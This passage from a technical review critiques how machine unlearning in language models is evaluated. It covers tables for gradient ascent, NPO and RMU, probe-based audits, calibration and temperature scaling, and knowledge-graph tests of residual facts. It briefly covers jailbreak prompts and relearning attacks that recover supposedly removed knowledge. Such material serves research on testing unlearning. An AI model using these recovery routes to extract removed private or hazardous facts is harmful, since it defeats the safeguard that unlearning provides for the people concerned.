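| Method | Removed facts, all questions | Removed facts, direct questions | Removed facts, jailbreak prompts | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.1% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 65.5% | 66.7% | 58.6% | 83.8% |
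| NPO | 69.3% | 67.2% | 72.9% | 83.7% |
| RMU | 56.9% | 49.4% | 64.5% | 83.8% |
| Known to unknown | 46.8% | 37.9% | 56.3% | 83.5% |

The retained scores are similar partly because Yamashita and colleagues stopped every method before its retained score fell by more than 10%. Their method caused the most forgetting within that limit. It also ranked first on Gemma-2-9B, where it lowered the score on removed facts from 80.1% to 57.1%. The method also lowered the attribute rate substantially in the middle and deeper layers. That drop is better evidence than the change in the features, because the method trains the features directly.

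The model still correctly answered almost half of the questions about people it was trained to forget, and more than half under jailbreak prompts. One possible reason is that this training uses only the person's name as input, and the same name may produce different activations in a long jailbreak prompt.

The method should make the model reply "I don't know", since it amplifies the features that produced refusals in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments. Yamashita and colleagues don't report whether it did. They score only whether the reply contains the right answer, so "I don't know" and a false birthplace both count as forgetting.

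### The familiar-name hypothesis

The results after gradient ascent suggest that unlearned models so often guess because they still recognize a person's name after losing the facts about that person. An ordinary chat model refuses to answer when a name is unfamiliar. This usually works, because the model has typically learned facts about people whose names it has seen often. Gradient ascent removes the answers but doesn't make the name register as unknown. If so, nothing triggers a refusal, and the model gives whichever answer now ranks first.

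The hypothesis should apply even more strongly to related facts. Unlearning Wattenbach may damage what the model knows about a colleague of his, but nothing in the training makes the colleague's name less familiar. The model would then answer questions about the colleague as readily as before, but less accurately.

Whether the hypothesis holds probably depends on which features control refusal. In Gemma and Llama, refusals followed the unknown-name feature. Since that feature stays inactive after gradient ascent, the model should guess. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, known-name features suppress a default refusal, so weakening them even partly should cause some refusals. The same internal change could therefore make one model guess and another admit ignorance. Yamashita and colleagues used Llama, for which the hypothesis is more plausible. Ferrando and colleagues found that the original Llama model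 often refuses questions about unknown names. The hypothesis explains little about models such as Bielik, which guess about unfamiliar names too.

A model that registers a name as unknown will refuse to answer only if training has connected that signal to refusal. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has separate internal representations of whether a question has an answer and of its tendency to abstain. After unlearning, a model might therefore register a removed name as unknown and still guess.

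Two experiments would test the hypothesis directly. In a model unlearned with gradient ascent, researchers could amplify the unknown-name features for a removed person and see whether the model refuses more often. They could also compare refusal rates after Yamashita and colleagues' method and after gradient ascent, at the same level of forgetting. If refusals didn't rise in either case, familiarity would not be what makes the model guess instead of refusing.

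The measurements behind the hypothesis rely on sparse autoencoders fitted to the original model, and unlearning may shift the activations so that the old features no longer describe them well. An unknown-name feature could then stay inactive even if the model represents the name as unfamiliar in a slightly different direction. Yamashita and colleagues don't report whether the features still separate other known names from unknown ones in the unlearned model, which would be a simple check.

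The models may also have been badly damaged. Yamashita and colleagues measured the features after gradient ascent had suppressed all the answers, where possible, and they say that pushing it that far usually harms other knowledge severely. Such a model may produce gibberish instead of a guess. The almost unchanged attribute rate suggests that the processing of the name was largely intact, so the damage may lie in later processing steps. A checkpoint with less aggressive unlearning would be a fairer test.

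There is no retrained model for comparison, so nobody knows how strongly the unknown-name features should respond to a real person the model never read about. Yamashita and colleagues used invented authors as their examples of unknown names, and Brzezinka found that activations separate invented athletes from real but obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82. Part of the unknown-name signal may therefore reflect that a name is made up, in which case even a perfectly forgotten real person would never look fully unknown.

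All the removed targets were also people. Questions about hazardous biology often contain no unusual name, so every word in such a question could be familiar to a model whether or not it can answer it.

### Traces of the forget set

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used a linear probe to predict from a model's activations on a text whether the text belonged to the forget set. On TOFU, the probe could still do this after each of the five unlearning methods they tested, even where standard scores suggested that unlearning had succeeded.

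They then compared each unlearned model with its original. Let $Y$ be the membership label, and let $B$ and $U$ be the activations of the original and the unlearned model on the same text. The information that the original model's activations carry about the label, $I(Y;B)$, splits into two parts,

$$I(Y;B) = I_{\mathrm{erased}} + I_{\mathrm{residual}},$$

where the residual part is also present in $U$ and the erased part is not. To estimate the residual part, Goel and colleagues trained one probe on each model to predict the label, and penalized the two for giving different predictions. The table shows their results in bits for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with the sums added.

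| Method | Erased | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

For a retrained model, the residual was 0.002 bits. This control is important because a probe might have learned to separate the removed authors from the retained ones by name alone.

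$I(Y;B)$ depends only on the original model, so every row for a given model should have the same sum. Instead, the sums range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits on Llama, from 0.57 to 0.85 on Gemma, and from 0.70 to 0.93 on Qwen. If the true total for Llama were 0.89 bits, gradient ascent would have erased 0.48 bits, more than twice the reported amount. The order of the methods is the same on all three models and is more trustworthy than the amounts.

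The residual is also ambiguous, because two probes can agree on the label even if they rely on different clues. A mark that unlearning itself leaves on forget-set texts would therefore count as residual knowledge. RMU should leave an especially clear mark, so its low residual is surprising. Goel and colleagues did find that, across models and methods, higher residuals went with more successful attempts to recover removed knowledge. The correlations were 0.45 to 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data.

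### A probe score compared with the model's uncertainty

Goel and colleagues used the same kind of probe to decide when an unlearned model should decline to answer. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of forget-set membership according to the probes on the original and the unlearned model, the risk score is

$$\text{risk} = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}\,\bigl(1 - |p_1 - p_2|\bigr).$$

The risk is high only when both probes identify the question as part of the forget set. For a question about the writing style of Xin Lee Williams, a removed author, the probes gave 0.92 and 0.85, and the risk was 0.82. For a question about a book by Hsiao Yun-Hwa, they gave 0.95 and 0.17. The probe on the unlearned model no longer identified that question, so the risk was only 0.12, below the best threshold of 0.48, and the model would answer.

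The comparison method has the model decline whenever the entropy of its next-token distribution is high, which uses confidence more directly as a warning signal. The results are for Llama after RMU. *Forget quality* is the p-value of TOFU's truth-ratio test, where higher is better, and *utility* combines several scores for the abilities the model should keep.

| Rule for declining | Forget quality | Utility |
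|---|---|---|
| Never decline | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| High entropy | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| High risk score | 0.83 | 0.49 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that a model can remain confident about removed data when unlearning has failed. That is plausible, but it is not a failure of self-knowledge, because a model that still remembers a fact should be confident about it. The risk score is meant to find questions the model may still be able to answer, which are the dangerous ones for privacy. High entropy marks questions the model is unsure of, so it is the wrong signal for finding them. The experiment doesn't test whether entropy would help a user who is worried about false answers rather than remembered ones.

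The comparison also favors the probe because it learned from examples labeled as forget set or retain set, while the entropy rule had no such labels. A developer with those labels could keep a list of the removed authors and decline any question that mentions one, so comparing the probe with that list would be a harder test.

The size of the advantage is uncertain as well. At a forget quality of 0.72, the difference from the retrained model is already not statistically significant, so a rise to 0.83 is not a proportionate improvement. Goel and colleagues also don't explain how questions the model declines to answer count toward a score calculated from answer probabilities.

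Across the five methods, the risk score did not help most where the most knowledge remained. Forget quality rose by 0.09 after gradient ascent, which left the most knowledge (0.41 bits), by 0.04 after NPO, and by 0.11 after RMU, which left the least (0.08 bits). If the score worked by detecting leftover knowledge, it should have helped more after gradient ascent than after RMU. The probe may instead have helped mainly by recognizing questions about removed authors.

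### A probe of ability to answer, before and after

No published study appears to have trained a probe on a model before unlearning to predict whether the model can answer a question, and then applied that probe after unlearning. Dingeto's work comes closest, but its probe detects which answer the model recognizes, not whether the model will answer correctly.

Researchers could train such a probe on the original model to predict which answers will be right, freeze it, and apply it to the unlearned model. The most important test questions are about related facts that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model gets wrong. If the probe's predicted chance of a correct answer dropped for these questions but stayed high for facts that survived, the activations would contain information about which facts the model had lost. If it stayed high for both, the probe must have been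 tracking the general difficulty or familiarity of the questions.

A fall on all questions would be harder to interpret, because unlearning may have moved the activations away from those the probe was trained on. Fitting a second probe to the unlearned model would show whether the information is still there in another form. Adding random noise to the original model's weights, as Anand did for knowledge editing, would show how much of the fall any weight change as large as the one from unlearning would cause.

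Even a positive probe result would not mean that the model uses the information. Bielik's activations separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, but its answers hardly ever reflected that distinction. Researchers would also need to check whether the model's confidence and refusals follow the probe's predictions.

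## Using confidence to test what knowledge remains

Evaluators also use a model's probabilities to decide whether it has forgotten a fact. If an unlearned model gives "Rantzau" a probability of 0.02 as Wattenbach's birthplace, they may conclude that it has forgotten where he was born. That works only if the model's confidence means the same as it did before unlearning. Shukla and Modi conclude that calibration error on TOFU stays low after unlearning, but their figures for the retained authors support this for all four methods only when the model had to forget 1% of the authors.

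### Inferring a removed fact from surviving ones

A model may lose a fact and still know others that imply it. Wei, Niu and colleagues built a test around this possibility in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. They write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Bridgewater Township, is located in, Somerset County". They ask the model whether the relation holds, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and compute the entropy of the three probabilities in bits:

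$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A fact enters the model's graph of knowledge if "Yes" is the most probable option and $H$ is at most 1. This threshold is lenient, since a "Yes" with probability 0.5 passes when a single alternative has the other 0.5.

The facts come from YAGO3-10, a collection of over a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia. For each of 200 facts to be removed, Wei and colleagues look for chains of up to three other facts that lead from its subject to its object. A judge model, OpenAI's o4-mini, receives the chains that the unlearned model still affirms, with their entropies, and rates from 0 to 5 how well they support the removed fact.

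One of their chains concerns Bridgewater Township in New Jersey. The probabilities below follow from the published entropies. Most are ranges because different splits between "No" and "Unknown" can give the same entropy.

| Fact | Entropy before | Entropy after | "Yes" before | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater is in Somerset County (removed) | 0.591 | 1.477 | 0.86 to 0.89 | at most 0.52 |
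| Bridgewater borders Bernardsville | 0.202 | 0.389 | 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| Bernardsville is in Somerset County | 0.455 | 0.757 | 0.90 to 0.93 | 0.78 to 0.85 |

If the two surviving facts are independent, the model's confidence in them implies a joint probability of 0.72 to 0.80. Bordering towns don't always share a county. If four in five do (a figure invented for illustration), the chain alone gives the removed fact a probability of 0.58 to 0.64. When asked directly, the model gives it at most 0.52. The model's other answers therefore still point to the removed fact, even though it looks forgotten when the model is asked about it directly.

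The judge's instructions give each range of entropies a verbal label, and "Not Confident" covers 0.75 to 1. The second surviving fact is in that range even though its "Yes" has a probability of at least 0.78, so the judge may underrate chains that contain such facts.

To check the judge, Wei and colleagues had three doctoral students rate 50 removed facts under the same instructions, after hiding some supporting facts at random. They report a strong correlation between the students' ratings and o4-mini's. In one disagreement, the human rating was 0 and o4-mini's was 5. The human raters had overlooked the removed fact itself in the list of 47 facts.

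Another disagreement shows that the graph can contain false links. The human rating was 4 and o4-mini's was 1 for the claim that Mooresville, North Carolina, is in Iredell County. The chain behind the human rating included the statement that Mecklenburg County is in Pineville, but Pineville is a town in Mecklenburg County. The tested model had affirmed that false statement with a probability of at least 0.93. If a model tends to agree with whatever it is asked, its graph will fill with false links, and a high probability of "Yes" won't be evidence of knowledge. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extracted facts may be inaccurate.

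### How far direct tests overstate forgetting

The forgetting score is the average relative fall in the judge's rating,

$$\text{score} = \frac{f_{\text{before}} - f_{\text{after}}}{f_{\text{before}}},$$

where $f$ is the rating for one removed fact. A score of 1 means that nothing supports the fact any longer, and 0 means no change. Wei and colleagues compute it once from the removed fact alone and once from the whole graph. They do this for five unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, training either all the weights or small added matrices, and presenting the removed facts either as sentences or as questions. That makes 40 comparisons.

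The graph gave a lower forgetting score than direct tests in all 40 cases. The score was at least 20% lower in 33 of them and more than 30% lower in 27. These percentages are large partly because many methods forgot very little to begin with. In one case the score went from 0.037 to −0.003, a fall of 108%. In absolute terms, the median difference was about 0.08 and the largest was 0.30. Direct tests therefore consistently overstated forgetting, but usually by a modest amount.

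The table shows some of the results for Llama. SCRUB trains the model to imitate the original model on retained facts and to differ from it on removed ones. The last column is the share of answers about neighboring, irrelevant facts that stayed the same.

| Method | Removed facts presented as | Score, fact alone | Score, whole graph | Neighboring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, added matrices | Sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 98.9% |
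| NPO, added matrices | Questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | Questions | 0.796 | 0.622 | 26.2% |
| SCRUB, all weights | Questions | 0.959 | 0.658 | 14.5% |

The two highest scores come from models that changed most of their answers to neighboring questions. Their MMLU accuracy stayed within half a point of the original's 63.3%, so a test of general knowledge would not have detected the damage. The training questions had the same "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" format as the test, and gradient ascent on them may mainly have trained the model not to answer "Yes". Some of these models sometimes gave none of the three options. So a low probability of "Yes" may reflect the question's format more than whether the model still knows the fact.

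The experiment also has no retrained model for comparison. A model that had never read which county Bridgewater is in, but knew about the towns around it, would favor Somerset County too. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) makes this point in general terms. Suppressing only the exact answer leaves its paraphrases untouched, while suppressing a wide range of answers removes probability that the retained facts justify. If a retrained model would give those answers a total probability of 0.30 and training lowers that total to 0.05, the unlearned model is wrong by at least 0.25.

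Some inferences that Wei and colleagues count as failures are correct behavior by the retrained-model standard. Their stricter definition makes more sense for secrets, because an attacker who infers a secret does the same harm as one who reads it.

### Temperature scaling

Both this test and its successor depend on *temperature scaling*, a correction that divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

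$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The ranking of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Researchers choose the $T$ that best matches confidence to accuracy on questions with known answers.

Wang and colleagues' method unlearns a fact along with some of the facts that support it. They used questions with four options plus "Unknown", fitted a temperature for each model on 400 items, and tested it on 200 others. The best temperatures were 1.6 for Qwen3.5-27B and 1.3 for Gemma4-31B. The table also includes Wei and colleagues' results for the smaller models.

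| Model | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.144 | 0.062 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.077 | 0.075 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.475 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.083 | 0.067 |

On 200 items, a perfectly calibrated model would show a calibration error of about 0.07 by chance if its answers were spread evenly across ten bins, and less if they clustered at high confidence. Gemma's change of 0.002 is therefore meaningless, but Qwen3.5-27B's improvement is probably real. Llama-3-8B's large error came from underconfidence, so its correction must have used a temperature below 1.

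Both teams must have fitted their temperatures before unlearning, because they used the corrected confidence to choose which facts to remove. Neither reports fitting a new temperature afterwards, but both also apply the corrected confidence to the unlearned models, and their forgetting scores depend on it.

Reusing the original model's temperature after unlearning can make a fact the model still knows look forgotten. Suppose the original model gives the right option a raw probability of 0.95 and splits the rest evenly among the other four options. At $T = 1.6$ this becomes 0.79. Suppose unlearning then shrinks all the logits, so that the raw probability falls to 0.50, but the model still ranks the right option first and is right as often as before. The old temperature turns 0.50 into 0.37. Wang and colleagues score a chain of facts by the relative fall in the confidence of its weakest fact.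 Here, the fall from 0.79 to 0.37 gives a forgetting score of 0.53, although the model has forgotten nothing. A new temperature of about 0.51 would restore the confidence to 0.79.

The evaluator can also make the opposite error. If the logits stay the same but the model now answers only half of such questions correctly, the corrected confidence remains 0.79, and the evaluator credits the model with knowledge it has lost.

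Some of the results from Wang and colleagues look like a shift in the confidence scale. When they trained only small added matrices on Qwen3.5-27B and unlearned only the target facts, three of the five methods had negative forgetting scores. The lowest score, −0.643, was for gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set. It means that confidence in the weakest fact of each chain rose by an average of 64%. Unlearning 100 facts about Harry Potter is unlikely to have taught the model that much about related facts. Training on the retain set may have sharpened the model's probabilities generally, although NPO without such training also scored below zero (−0.168).

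Fitting a new temperature on retained facts after unlearning would correct a shift that affects all questions equally. It would not help if the method changed the logits for removed facts differently from the rest, because no single temperature could then suit both groups. RMU is designed to change activations differently for the two groups.

### Facts known to be present, absent or suppressed

A good way to check a test for remaining knowledge is to try it on models whose state is already known. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B the birth cities of 108 invented people, drawn from a list of 12 cities. The models were to forget 48 of these people and remember 60, and another 48 invented people served as controls whom no model ever learned about. Three kinds of model provide the reference points:

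- In the *present* model, which learned all 108 cities, the facts are intact.
- In the *absent* model, retrained without the 48 people, the facts were never there.
- In the *suppressed* model, NPO changed only the upper layers. The frozen lower layers process every name exactly as in the present model, so they still carry the facts.

For each test, Kaleem uses AUROC to compare the scores of the 48 removed people with their scores in the absent model, which never learned the facts about them. A value of 0.5 means that the test cannot distinguish the tested model from the absent model. Values above 0.5 suggest remaining knowledge, and values below 0.5 mean that the scores are lower than in the absent model.

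Asking the models for the cities did not separate suppression from absence. AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.55 on the original questions, and between 0.51 and 0.58 on reworded ones. Four other tests did separate them. The *logit lens* applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which answer already scores highest there. The *relearning* test trains the model on half of the removed people and measures how much its accuracy improves on the other half. The table gives the results for Qwen3-0.6B.

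| Test | Suppressed | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last layer | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88 to 0.99 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the removed answer | 0.10 to 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.17 |

The probe and the relearning test give conflicting results for RMU. The probe results resemble those for a model that never learned the facts, but the model recovers them quickly. That would make sense if RMU had moved all the removed names in the same direction, because training on some of them could then undo the shift for the rest. The quick recovery also limits what Dingeto's probe can establish, since its results can fall to the level of unknown facts even when the knowledge has not been removed. For NPO the relearning evidence is weaker, because 0.58 to 0.61 is close to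 0.5 and Kaleem ran this test on only one absent model, so we can't tell how much the results vary by chance.

How far activations move during unlearning is weak evidence of which information they lost. One proposed test counts unlearning as specific if activations for the removed people moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for the controls, but it failed on cases with a known answer. On GPT-2, it rejected a procedure that provably erases all the information a linear probe could use. On Qwen3, it accepted a model in which the information was only suppressed.

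These results come from very small models and facts with one-word answers, and freezing the lower layers is only one way to hide a fact. They are stronger evidence about which tests can fail than about which tests will succeed on a larger model.

### What a low probability can mean

The probability of the removed answer was the only measure that flagged every unlearned model. It needs a reference point, because even a model that never learned a fact can give the right answer a very low probability. If the absent models had spread their probability evenly over the 12 cities, the log-probability of the right city would have been −2.5. Instead, it averaged −9.0 on GPT-2 and −11.4 on Qwen3. The absent models had learned to complete these sentences from examples about other people, so they were presumably confident in a wrong city. An evaluator using a fixed cutoff would mistake that confidence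 for suppression.

A low probability for a removed fact can indicate absence, suppression or general damage. With *absence*, the probability matches that of a model that never learned the fact. With *suppression*, it is lower than that model's, specifically for the removed facts. With *general damage*, it is also lower for facts that no model learned. Kaleem's control people help distinguish suppression from general damage, as the table shows. Each figure is a difference in average log-probability, and a difference of 2.3 corresponds to a factor of ten.

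| Model | Fall for controls | Additional fall for removed people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, NPO | 15.9 | 7.8 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3, NPO | 11.4 | 26.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

Two-thirds of the fall on GPT-2 was general damage. RMU caused almost no general damage to Qwen3, since its figure of 1.2 is within the margin of error. High entropy is ambiguous in the same way, because ignorance and general damage can both flatten the probabilities. Goel and colleagues compared high entropy with a probe-based score as a reason to decline to answer.

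In one extreme case, Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove the target facts and all their supporting facts from Gemma4-31B. The forgetting score was a perfect 1.000, but every answer about neighboring facts changed, and the score on a set of reasoning tasks fell from 0.814 to zero. They count a chain of facts as broken if the model gets any of them wrong, so a model that gets everything wrong receives the best forgetting score.

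The additional fall for removed people has two possible explanations. Unlearning may have made the right city less likely than the wrong ones, which requires some trace of which city is right. Or it may have made every city less likely for those people, which requires only that the model recognize their names. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations only by comparing the right answer with wrong answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues did this with four options per question. In their unlearned model, the right answer was the least likely option for 24.17% of the questions, so an attacker who always picked the least likely option would do no better than chance (25%).

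Agreement with a retrained model can also mislead if evaluators check it only on familiar wordings. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to nine small models from five families, unlearned some of the facts and compared the results with retrained models. Unlearned models that matched the retrained ones on the training wordings had a loss on other wordings 2.82 lower than if they had never learned the facts. This corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher, so these models still had the knowledge.

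Kaleem cites the 2.82 as the same finding as the very low answer probabilities, but it indicates the opposite. Yang and Yeung do have another result that agrees with Kaleem's, in which gradient ascent and NPO pushed the loss on removed facts far above that of the retrained models. Neither method sets a level at which the loss should stop rising, which *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching* calls the missing targets problem. One model could show both patterns, giving the answer too little probability in the wording used for unlearning and too much in another.

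A single retrained model is not an exact reference either. When Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining, the loss on one fact in ten differed by more than 0.93, a factor of 2.5 in probability. They also devised a check that needs no retrained model. It measures how much the loss on each removed fact has changed since before the model learned the facts, and compares this with the change for similar facts that the model never learned. If the loss has fallen further on the removed facts, some knowledge remains. The check rejected the original model in all 45 test runs and accepted the retrained model in 44.

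This check tests only for remaining knowledge, so a model still passes if it suppresses an answer too strongly. The check also requires a copy of the model from before it learned the facts. Researchers have one when they plant the facts themselves, but usually not when the model learned the facts in its original training.
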